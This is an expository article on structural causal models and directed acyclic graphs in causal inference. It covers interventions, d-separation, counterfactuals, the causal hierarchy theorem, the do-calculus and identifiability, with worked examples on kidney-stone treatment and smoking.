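# Structural causal models and directed acyclic graphs as a foundation for causal learning in machine learning

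## What a structural causal model and its graph say

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random noise term. Its directed acyclic graph (DAG) has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows that returns to its start. Much of machine learning and parts of statistics, epidemiology and economics use this pair to define cause and effect. Causal inference starts from a graph that the researcher supplies and uses data to work out the effect of an action. Causal discovery tries to infer the graph itself.

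Most machine learning estimates a probability distribution, or some part of one. A classifier trained on hospital records learns how symptoms and diseases occur together in those records, and it predicts well as long as new patients come from the same population. But the distribution does not determine what would happen if somebody changed something. For example, nothing in the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases shows whether curing a symptom would cure the disease (Pearl, 2010, *The Foundations of Causal Inference*).

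### Seeing and doing

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig et al., 1986) shows how much predicting an outcome can differ from acting to change it. The study compared ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery (treatment A below) and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm.

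| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B looks better overall, yet A did better on both small and large stones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because large stones are harder to clear by either method, and three quarters of the patients who had A had large stones, against 23% of those who had B. Stone size is a confounder, which means it is a common cause of two variables, here treatment and recovery, and makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

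Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, use these data to separate two questions. One concerns seeing: among the patients who happened to get A, what share recovered? The answer is 78%. The other concerns doing: what share would recover if every patient got A? For that, the success rates for small and large stones need the weights that the two sizes have among all 700 patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 large ones:

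A: 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 ≈ 0.832

B: 0.87 × 357/700 + 0.69 × 343/700 ≈ 0.782

So A comes out ahead, 83% to 78%, which is nearly the overall result with the labels swapped. (With 700 patients the difference between the treatments is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would make it so.)

The table alone does not justify the reweighting. If the columns recorded something that the treatment itself changes, such as high or low blood pressure a week later, and doctors had assigned the treatments at random, the counts could be exactly the same. The right comparison would then be the unadjusted one, 78% against 83%, because part of each treatment's effect on recovery would run through blood pressure. The same table can therefore support opposite advice, depending on which variable causes which. An SCM expresses this causal knowledge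 in a form we can calculate with.

### The equations and the graph

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build an SCM from four components: the variables that the model explains, the noise variables, whose values come from outside the model, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function has the form

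Xⱼ := fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ)

where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ (its "parents" in the graph) and Nⱼ for its noise. Write Z for stone size, T for treatment and R for recovery, and the kidney-stone model has three lines:

Z := f_Z(N_Z)

T := f_T(Z, N_T)

R := f_R(Z, T, N_R)

N_T covers everything apart from stone size that affects the choice of treatment, and N_R covers everything apart from stone size and treatment that affects recovery. Simulating a patient means drawing the three noise values at random and then computing Z, T and R in that order, with no further randomness.

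The sign := marks an assignment, which, unlike an equation, has a direction. Pearl illustrates the difference with an equation of the kind that the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote a century ago, y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which a reader might take to mean that the symptom causes the disease. Wright prevented this misreading by drawing a diagram next to the equation, with an arrow from disease to symptom and none back.

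The DAG of an SCM has an arrow into Xⱼ from every variable that appears in the function for Xⱼ. In the kidney stone example, the arrows are Z → T, Z → R and T → R. The graph shows the arguments of each function but not its form, so it does not show whether recovery falls gradually with stone size or drops at some threshold. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, whereas the arrow from T to R allows an effect of any strength.

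### From the equations to the adjustment formula

The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into factors, one variable at a time:

P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_d | x₁, …, x_d₋₁)

This holds for every ordering of the variables and has no causal content. Now choose an ordering in which causes come before their effects, which an acyclic graph always permits. Every variable ahead of Xⱼ is then a function of the noise terms ahead of Nⱼ. Suppose Nⱼ is independent of those. Once the direct causes of Xⱼ have definite values, the only thing in fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ) that can still vary is Nⱼ, and the other earlier variables carry no information about it. Each factor therefore shrinks to the probability of a variable given its direct causes:

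P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁ | pa₁) · P(x₂ | pa₂) · … · P(x_d | pa_d)

The kidney-stone graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so its factorisation, P(z) · P(t | z) · P(r | z, t), is the chain rule and excludes no distribution. Only a graph with missing arrows excludes some distributions. Peters and colleagues give an example with four variables and the arrows X₃ → X₁, X₁ → X₂, X₂ → X₄ and X₃ → X₄. Its factorisation is P(x₃) · P(x₁ | x₃) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₄ | x₂, x₃), so X₂ does not depend on X₃ once X₁ is known, and X₄ does not depend on X₁ once X₂ and X₃ are known.

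An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. It replaces the assignment for X by the constant x and leaves the other assignments alone. Under do(T = A) the kidney-stone model becomes Z := f_Z(N_Z), T := A, R := f_R(Z, A, N_R). Treatment no longer responds to stone size, so the factor P(t | z) drops out of the joint distribution and the other two stay:

P(z, r | do(T = A)) = P(z) · P(r | z, T = A)

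Summing over the sizes gives the adjustment formula, which is the calculation that put A ahead:

P(r | do(T = A)) = Σ_z P(r | z, T = A) · P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability differs from it in one term:

P(r | T = A) = Σ_z P(r | z, T = A) · P(z | T = A)

The observed success rate of A weights the two stone sizes by their shares among the patients who had A, 25% small and 75% large, while the success rate if everyone were given A weights them by their shares among all patients, 51% and 49%. The formula can be used in practice only if some patients with each size of stone received each treatment, because otherwise there is no data for one of the success rates.

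The adjustment formula is an example of identification, which means showing that the available data and the assumed graph are enough to compute a causal quantity. The formula gives the success rate expected if all 700 patients had been made to have open surgery, even though this was never done. A randomised trial physically deletes the arrows into T, because treatment is assigned by coin toss instead of the doctor's judgement. Seeing and doing then give the same answer.

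Interventions make it possible to define a causal effect exactly. *From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one or the other gives Y different distributions. Its example is two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. One directly causes the trait, while the other only shares a common cause with it. Both are equally useful to a statistical model for predicting the trait, but switching off the first gene reduces the trait and switching off the second leaves it unchanged. Peters and colleagues give another example with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂. They choose the noise so that X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does, but changing Y still requires acting on X₁.

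### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

In a graph of a dozen variables, the implied independences are hard to see from the factorisation. They can be found graphically using only three patterns, each with a middle variable M.

In a chain X → M → Y, the variables X and Y are normally dependent, but they become independent once M is known, because X affects Y only through M.

In a fork, X ← M → Y, X and Y are also correlated unless M is held fixed, but here the correlation arises because M causes both. Peters and colleagues give an example from ophthalmology, in which a 1999 study found more short-sightedness among children who slept with a night light. Two later studies attributed the correlation to the parents, because short-sighted parents are more likely to leave a light on and their children are more likely to inherit the condition. In a model with that structure, the correlation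 vanishes among children whose parents have the same eyesight.

In a collider, X → M ← Y, by contrast, X and Y start out independent and become dependent once M is known. Suppose good looks and friendliness are unrelated among men, and men who have both are usually in a relationship. Among single men, the two traits then correlate negatively, because a handsome man who is single is probably not very friendly. This is Berkson's paradox, which arises whenever a data set contains only cases selected on a common effect.

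Longer paths combine these patterns. A path is any sequence of variables in which arrows join the neighbours, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables *blocks* a path if

- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects further down the graph is in S.

S *d-separates* X and Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given S in every distribution that factorises according to the graph.

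In the four-variable graph above, two paths join X₂ and X₃. Conditioning on X₁ blocks the chain X₃ → X₁ → X₂. The other path, X₂ → X₄ ← X₃, has a collider at X₄, so it is blocked unless we condition on X₄. X₂ and X₃ are therefore independent given X₁. Conditioning on X₄ as well opens the second path, so the graph no longer implies that they are independent.

The chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← M → Y both imply only that X and Y are independent given M, so independence tests cannot tell them apart, however much data there is. DAGs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved in 1991 that two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not connected.

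The same reasoning shows which variables to adjust for. A set of variables satisfies the backdoor criterion if it contains no effect of the treatment and blocks every path that begins with an arrow into the treatment. In the kidney-stone graph the only such path is T ← Z → R, and Z blocks it. The adjustment formula holds for any set that meets the criterion. Adjusting for every recorded variable is therefore not a safe default, because some may be colliders, and conditioning on a collider creates the kind of non-causal correlation that adjustment is meant to remove. If no set meets the criterion, the effect may still be identifiable. If it is, Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, is enough to find it.

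### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual states what would have happened to the same unit had something been different. It goes beyond an intervention because it uses what is already known about that unit. For example, in the model Y := 2X + U, where U is the noise, a unit with X = 1 and Y = 3 must have U = 1. Had X been 0 for that unit, Y would have been 1.

1. Infer the noise. From 3 = 2 · 1 + U it follows that U = 1.
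2. Change the equation. Replace the assignment for X by X := 0, and keep U = 1.
3. Predict. Y = 2 · 0 + 1 = 1.

If U averages zero in the population, then do(X = 0) gives an average Y of 0. The answer for this unit is 1 because the observation showed that its noise was above average. In some models, the observation does not determine the noise exactly, so the calculation uses a probability distribution over the values that remain possible.

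Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example that distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. Intervening to make you say tails instead of heads has no effect on your expected winnings, but given that you said heads and lost, the counterfactual effect of saying tails is $10,000.

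A DAG with its distributions is enough for interventions, but counterfactuals in general also depend on the SCM's functions. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two SCMs in which the only noise is two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and U₁ decides whether a patient gets a treatment. In the first model, the patient survives if U₂ = 1, treated or not. In the second, treated patients survive if U₂ = 1 and untreated patients survive if U₂ = 0. In both models half of the patients survive, with or without treatment, so no trial, however large, could distinguish the models. But if a treated patient died, U₂ must be 0, so without treatment that patient would still have died in the first model and would have survived in the second. Peters and colleagues construct a similar pair of models that also share the same graph.

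### What each assumption buys

Most definitions of a structural causal model include acyclicity and modularity, and some also include independent noise. The Markov condition follows from the definition when the noise is independent. Faithfulness is a separate assumption that only certain methods need.

**Acyclicity** means that no variable causes itself, directly or through others. The variables can therefore be computed in order, causes before effects, so each draw of the noise gives every variable exactly one value and the model has exactly one distribution. SCMs with feedback loops need extra conditions to guarantee that a solution exists.

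**Independent noise** and **causal sufficiency** amount to the same requirement. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the model omits no common cause of its variables. If the model does omit one, that cause becomes part of the noise terms of both its effects and makes those terms dependent on each other. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where an observer learns only their sum and difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, the difference must be 0. If the observer instead writes down 2 as the sum regardless of the dice, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six. The sum and difference don't affect each other, and are dependent only because the same dice determine both.

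The factorisation above relies on the noise variables being independent, and so does deleting one factor while keeping the others. Definitions differ on whether to require this independence. Peters and colleagues include it in their definition, as do Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues allow dependent noise and call the independent case "Markovian". Wang and colleagues avoid the term SCM because the literature has used it for both cases. When the noise is dependent, researchers usually draw a two-headed arrow between the affected variables, and some effects are still identifiable.

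In practice, this is often the hardest assumption to defend. If the patients' general health influenced both the choice of treatment and the recovery, then adjusting for stone size alone may give the wrong answer, and adjusting for health as well could reverse the conclusion again. Peters and colleagues note that such reversals could in principle continue without end. However, omitting a common cause is not always harmful. They also describe a hidden common cause with four equally likely values, where one binary digit of the value affects X and the other affects Y. Because the two digits are independent, a model of X and Y alone still correctly predicts the effect of every intervention.

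Under the **Markov condition**, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. This can be proved for an acyclic SCM with independent noise, but researchers who start from a graph and a distribution, without equations, have to assume it. The condition implies that every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence that can be tested in data. If the data violate one of these independences, the graph is wrong somewhere.

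**Faithfulness** is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. A violation requires a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly. Let M := 2X + N_M and Y := 3M − 6X + N_Y. Each unit of X raises Y by 6 through M and lowers it by 6 directly, so X and Y are independent although two causal routes connect them. Estimating an effect from a known graph does not require faithfulness. Causal discovery methods that delete an arrow whenever they find an independence do require it, since in this example they would wrongly conclude that X has no effect on Y. Spirtes and colleagues proved that in linear models exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But as Wang and colleagues report, near-cancellations can take up a substantial part of the space of possible distributions,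 and with a finite sample a near-cancellation looks much like an exact one.

**Modularity**, also called autonomy or invariance, is the assumption that one mechanism can change while all the others stay the same. The meaning of do(X = x) depends on this assumption, because without it we would have no reason to think that forcing the treatment leaves the function f_R unchanged. Real systems can violate it. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter patients' behaviour or the way they report the outcome, and Peters and colleagues mention mechanisms that design or evolution has tuned to one another. Such violations are hard to detect from observational data because, as Pearl stresses, causal assumptions cannot be verified without experimental control.

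### Origins

Wright first paired equations with diagrams when he developed path diagrams between 1918 and 1921, partly to study heredity in guinea pigs. He did not think the method could find causes on its own, and wrote in 1923 that "prior knowledge of the causal relations is assumed as prerequisite". Economists took up the equations, and in 1943 Trygve Haavelmo interpreted them as statements about hypothetical controlled experiments. Jacob Marschak stressed in 1950 that structural equations remain valid under certain changes to the system. In 1953 Herbert Simon showed how a set of equations can determine a causal order among its variables without referring to time. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold described an intervention in 1960 as "wiping out" an equation, which is still how the do-operator works. The causal interpretation then faded in the social sciences. By Pearl's account, many users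 of structural equations in the 1980s and 1990s treated them as summaries of correlations, and some textbooks dropped the word "causal".

Pearl, a computer scientist, came to the subject from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s he had used DAGs to store probabilities compactly, and had worked out d-separation for that purpose. Pearl says that a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, which showed how a diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable, helped him connect graphs to structural equations. Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed the graphical theory in parallel and applied it to causal discovery. As a result, the rule of deleting a factor has several names. Spirtes and his co-authors call it the "manipulation theorem" and Pearl calls it the "truncated factorisation", but the epidemiologist James Robins had published it first, in 1986, as the "g-formula".

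Few people dispute the mathematics of SCMs, but researchers disagree about what it is useful for. Some researchers think causal questions cannot be answered without a causal model of this kind. Two more ambitious views are that algorithms can learn causal graphs from data, and that machine learning as a whole should be built on causal mechanisms. Many statisticians reply that potential outcomes, the values an outcome would take under each treatment, are usually enough without a full SCM. Critics with complex systems in mind doubt that an SCM's separable mechanisms exist. Some machine learning researchers expect general learning systems to acquire causal knowledge without an explicit graph.

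## The view that causal questions cannot be answered without a causal model

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist at Columbia University, hold that observational data cannot answer a causal question without causal assumptions. Their argument is based partly on a theorem about how little observation alone can establish about the effects of actions, and partly on methods that use a graph to determine whether an effect can be calculated from the data and, if so, how.

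### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, which covers what we can learn by observing. The second is intervention, and the third is counterfactuals.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and nearly all of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Here X = 1 means taking the drug, Y = 1 means survival, and Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the drug.

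| Level | Question | Quantity | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 74% (32% of those who did not take it) |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 25% (40% if nobody took it) |
| Counterfactual | How many of those who died without the drug would have survived with it? | P(Y(1) = 1 given X = 0, Y = 0) | 2% |

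The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave it to the people it helps, but giving it to everyone would do great harm. Analysis at the counterfactual level also shows that the doctors chose well, since the drug would have saved almost none of the untreated patients who died and would have killed 89% of those who survived.

A complete SCM is enough to answer all of these questions. Answers at a higher level also determine those at lower levels, since observing is the special case of intervening on nothing, and counterfactuals include the results of single interventions. The dispute is about getting from data at a lower level to answers at a higher one.

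### The causal hierarchy theorem

Let U be a fair coin, with values 0 and 1, and compare two SCMs:

X := U, Y := X

X := U, Y := U

In both models X and Y always match, and each value comes up half the time, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 every time if Y := X, and has no effect on Y if Y := U, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

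The data do rule out some answers. In half of all cases, X and Y are both 1 without intervention, so forcing X to 1 would change nothing in those cases. The probability that Y is 1 when X is forced to 1 must therefore be at least 0.5, and the two models give the lowest and highest values still possible.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of gap is normal. Two SCMs with the same observed variables *agree* at a level if they assign the same probability to every statement at that level. For a given SCM, a level *collapses* to a lower one if every SCM that agrees with the given SCM at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If the interventional level collapsed to the associational level, for example, observational data would determine the effect of every intervention.

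The causal hierarchy theorem applies to acyclic SCMs with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. Each SCM can be represented as a point in space, with SCMs that agree on every counterfactual sharing the same point. By the theorem, the points at which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which means they take up no volume. The levels "almost always" remain distinct in this sense. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of having a collapse, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5.

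Observational data never fully determine the effects of interventions, whatever the true model is. If some variable in the true model affects another, we can build a model that produces the same data but in which one noise variable determines every observed variable and no observed variable affects any other. If no variable in the true model affects another, we can add an effect that the data do not reveal. For example, toss two fair coins with sides labeled 0 and 1. Let X = 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and let Y equal the first coin, except that Y is also 1 if X = 1 while the coins show 0 and 1 in that order. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. X and Y are therefore independent in the data, but forcing X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

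In exceptional cases, experimental results determine every counterfactual. The model X := U, Y := X is one example, because any SCM that matches its experimental results must make Y equal to X whatever the noise is.

Answering a question at one level therefore takes knowledge from that level or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already expressed this idea as "no causes in, no causes out". The theorem does not require the knowledge to take a particular form. Researchers can answer a question about an intervention without a graph by running a randomised trial, which supplies interventional data directly. A statistician who assumes that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same records is also supplying causal knowledge. So the theorem shows that causal assumptions or experiments are necessary, but not that everyone needs an SCM.

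Some critics distrust results about sets of measure zero because they depend on the choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, gave a topological version, which depends instead on which models lie close to one another. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests wrongly confirms it no more often than a fixed rate at any sample size, and is certain to confirm it in the limit of infinite data if it is true. They proved that the cases in which experimental data determine every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which is topologically too small to contain any verifiable hypothesis. Even unlimited data from every conceivable experiment therefore could not confirm an assumption that allows counterfactuals in general to be inferred from experiments. This remains true when the time order of the variables is known,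 and the proof also covers models with infinitely many variables.

Suppose that in the coin model, Y has equalled X in every experiment so far. A model in which the two differ once in a billion trials fits the results about as well, but in that model experiments do not determine every counterfactual. A researcher can therefore never be sure of being in the exceptional case where they do. However, experiments in the one-in-a-billion model still come extremely close to determining the counterfactuals. Both theorems are about exact answers, and a range of possible answers can be narrow enough to be useful.

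### Why a larger network does not help

Pearl has written that deep-learning systems with only observational data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions". Neural networks can approximate any function, which might suggest that a large enough network could learn the true SCM from such data. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) worked out how far Pearl's claim is true.

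Xia and colleagues defined a neural causal model as an SCM whose functions are neural networks and whose noise variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. They proved that for every SCM with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. But they also proved that the hierarchy theorem still holds. For almost every SCM, some neural causal model reproduces the observational data perfectly but predicts different effects of interventions.

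Greater capacity does not help, because a network that can represent either coin model fits the data equally well with both, and training minimises only the mismatch with the data. If the network's design favours one model, the design acts as a causal assumption that nothing in the data supports. This limit comes from the data, so it does not apply to a network that also learns from the results of experiments.

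### What a graph adds

A graph that records only independences is not enough to answer causal questions. Suppose X is a fair coin, Z copies X, and Y copies Z, with a 10% chance of error in each copy. Running the chain backwards, from Y through Z to X, gives the same distribution and the same independences. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward chain.

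The arrows must therefore represent claims about interventions. For a causal graph without hidden common causes, Bareinboim and colleagues require two conditions beyond the Markov condition. First, once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, intervening on other variables must not affect it. Second, the variable must have the same distribution whether we set its direct causes to given values or observe them at those values. If both conditions hold, observational data determine the effect of every intervention, provided that every relevant combination of values occurs.

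Bareinboim and colleagues accept that most real problems have hidden common causes. The backdoor criterion handles some of these cases, because recorded variables can block a backdoor path (one that begins with an arrow into the treatment) even if the path passes through a hidden cause. To check whether a set of variables blocks all such paths, one can delete all arrows that leave the treatment and see whether the set d-separates treatment from outcome in the remaining graph.

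Sometimes no such set exists. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get lung cancer, and nobody has recorded who has it. The path smoking ← gene → cancer is open, and no recorded variable can block it. *Smoking (chapter 5)*, a worked example for pyAgrum, a software library that handles such graphs, tests this case, and the program returns "Effect not identifiable".

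Adding a variable can rescue the calculation. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only by way of smoking. The graph then has the arrows smoking → tar → cancer, with the gene pointing to smoking and cancer. We can find the effect of smoking on cancer by splitting it into two steps:

1. The effect of smoking on tar. No open backdoor path joins them, so the observed shares of smokers and non-smokers with tar are also the causal ones.
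2. The effect of tar on cancer. The path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer is open, but adjusting for smoking blocks it.

Putting the steps together gives the frontdoor formula, where X is smoking, Z is tar and Y is cancer:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)

The symbol x′ runs over both smoking and not smoking, whichever of them x is, because the second step averages over the whole population.

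Pearl's textbook *Causality* illustrates the formula with invented figures, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* works through. Half the population smokes.

| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |

In the raw figures, 85.25% of smokers have cancer and 9.75% of non-smokers do. For the frontdoor formula, begin with the effect of tar, giving smokers and non-smokers equal weight because each group is half the population:

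With tar: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

Without tar: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50

Tar is found in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, so the cancer rates that would follow from making everyone smoke, or making nobody smoke, are:

Smoking: 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.4525

Not smoking: 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.4975

On these figures, smoking slightly protects against cancer, with a rate of 45.25% with smoking and 49.75% without it. This is because smoking produces tar, and tar is associated with a lower cancer rate among both smokers and non-smokers. The higher raw cancer rate among smokers comes entirely from the gene. Pearl deliberately chose unrealistic numbers to produce this result.

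The calculation depends on the graph, and the same table fits more than one graph perfectly. Suppose instead that there is no such gene, and that smoking also harms the lungs in ways that do not involve tar. The difference in raw cancer rates is then the causal effect, so smoking raises the risk of cancer by 75.5 percentage points.

### The do-calculus

The backdoor criterion and the frontdoor formula are special cases of the do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995. Its three rules let us rewrite an expression that contains do to try to reach one that contains only observed probabilities. Each rule applies if a d-separation test holds on an altered version of the graph. Let X, Y, Z and W be non-overlapping sets of variables.

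1. Adding or removing an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Adding or removing an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and then the arrows into every member of Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of anything in W.

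Rule 1 applies ordinary d-separation to the system after the intervention on X. Rule 2 deletes the arrows out of Z, so any remaining dependence between Z and Y is non-causal. If there is none, setting Z and observing Z give the same distribution for Y. Rule 3 covers actions that do not affect Y. When W is empty, it deletes all the arrows into Z, so any remaining dependence between Z and Y must be an effect of Z.

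The frontdoor formula takes a few lines. The laws of probability allow us to split the effect by the value of tar:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x))

Rule 2 turns the observation z in the first factor into do(z), and rule 3 then removes do(x), because smoking has no effect on cancer once the amount of tar is fixed. This leaves P(y | do(z)), the effect of tar on cancer, which we can get by adjusting for smoking. Because no open backdoor path joins smoking and tar, rule 2 also turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z | x), and the right-hand side then contains no do.

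The rules also find formulas that people would be unlikely to guess. In a graph known as the napkin, the arrows are W → Z → X → Y, one hidden cause affects W and X, and another affects W and Y. We want the effect of X on Y. Neither the backdoor criterion nor the frontdoor formula applies, because adjusting for W, a collider, opens a path between the hidden causes, while leaving W out leaves open the path X ← Z ← W ← hidden cause → Y. Pearl recalls trying his usual shortcuts and writes, "I could not find a way out of the maze." Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus, which gives

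P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(x, y | z, w) · P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z, w) · P(w)

In 2006, Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, and independently Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the three rules are complete, meaning that if the graph and the observational data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules leads to a formula for it. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives an algorithm that finds the formula whenever one exists, and describes the graphs for which no formula exists. It does the same for counterfactuals computed from experiments. Other researchers later extended the completeness result to mixtures of observational and experimental data.

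This means that if the algorithm finds no formula, no analysis of the same data under the same assumptions will answer the question, and the researcher needs different data or further assumptions.

### When an effect is not identifiable

One can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two SCMs that have the same graph and the same observational data but give different values for the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues do this for the graph in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. This is the smoking graph when tar is not measured.

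In each of two causal models, a fair coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment. A quarter of treated patients and four fifths of untreated patients survive. The coin can also affect survival directly, but only in patients whose treatment differs from the one it assigned. In the first model, such patients always survive. In the second, patients who are treated despite being assigned no treatment have the same one-in-four chance of survival as other treated patients. Every patient in the records followed the coin's assignment, so both models produce the same data. But if everybody got the treatment, 5/8 would survive in the first model and 1/4 in the second.

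More records of the same kind would not narrow this gap, because they would not show how people who did not get the treatment would have fared with it. A randomised trial would provide that information, and an extra variable might too, as tar did for smoking.

Xia and colleagues turned the search for two disagreeing models into a training method. They build the graph into a neural causal model by giving each variable's network only that variable's direct causes and noise as inputs, and by letting networks share noise only where the graph shows a hidden common cause. They then train two copies to fit the same data, while pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. If both arrive at the same value, the effect is identifiable and that value is the answer. With perfect training and unlimited data, the method succeeds for exactly the same effects as the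 do-calculus. In practice the two values never match exactly, so the user has to choose how large a gap to tolerate. Xia and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 on eight graphs, four of which had an identifiable effect.

An effect is called "not identifiable" relative to the assumptions in the graph, which does not restrict the form of the functions. One of the four non-identifiable graphs in that experiment has a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, and an "instrument", a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Economists often assume in this situation that the equations are linear, which makes the effect identifiable, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

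### Carrying results to another population

A trial in one hospital does not directly show what a treatment would do in another. Pearl and Bareinboim call this problem transportability and treat it as another kind of identification. The researcher marks on the graph every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations, then uses the do-calculus to look for a formula that combines experiments from one population with observations from the other.

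Suppose a second hospital treats kidney stones in the same way as the first, but 80% of its patients have large stones. The only marked variable is stone size, Z. Writing P* for probabilities in the second hospital, the formula is

P*(r | do(t)) = Σ_z P(r | do(t), z) · P*(z)

The success rates for each size come from the first hospital and the mix of sizes from the second. With the rates in the earlier table, open surgery would succeed in 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 77% of cases, and the puncture method in 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 73%. If the surgeons in the second hospital are less skilled, the mechanism for recovery differs as well, and this formula does not apply.

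Even when the available data do not determine the exact effect in a new population, they may limit it to a range. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use such ranges to help a system that learns by trying out actions. The system can skip an action if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another. They also consider the case where the system has only an equivalence class of graphs, and work out which interventions could be optimal under at least one of them.

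### The objection that nobody has tested the graph

All of these methods take the graph as given, and the graph usually comes from a researcher's judgement. In the smoking example, two graphs that fitted the same data led to opposite conclusions about whether smoking causes cancer. A critic can reasonably object that numbers obtained with the do-calculus look like findings but depend on opinions about which arrows belong in the graph.

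Pearl and Bareinboim reply that, by the hierarchy theorem, nobody working from observational data can avoid causal assumptions, so researchers can only choose whether to state them. A study that reports an effect after adjusting for age, sex and income assumes that these variables are enough to remove the confounding. A graph shows the reasons for that assumption. A doctor who believes that smoking also harms the lungs in other ways can point to the missing arrow from smoking to cancer, and anyone can check that adding it invalidates the formula. This part of the reply is strong, but it shows only that graphs make errors easier to find, not that researchers who draw them make fewer.

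Researchers can also use data to test some of the assumptions. They can check the independences that a graph implies, and some graphs have further testable consequences. For example, the napkin formula has a value z on its right-hand side but not on its left, so it must give the same answer for every z, and a researcher can check whether it does.

Some graphs are much more testable than others. The smoking graph with tar, like the kidney-stone graph, is compatible with every distribution of its recorded variables, so no observational data on them could count against it. Even when a graph passes all its tests, independence tests cannot distinguish it from the other members of its Markov equivalence class. Researchers can also compare an estimate with the result of a trial, if one has been run.

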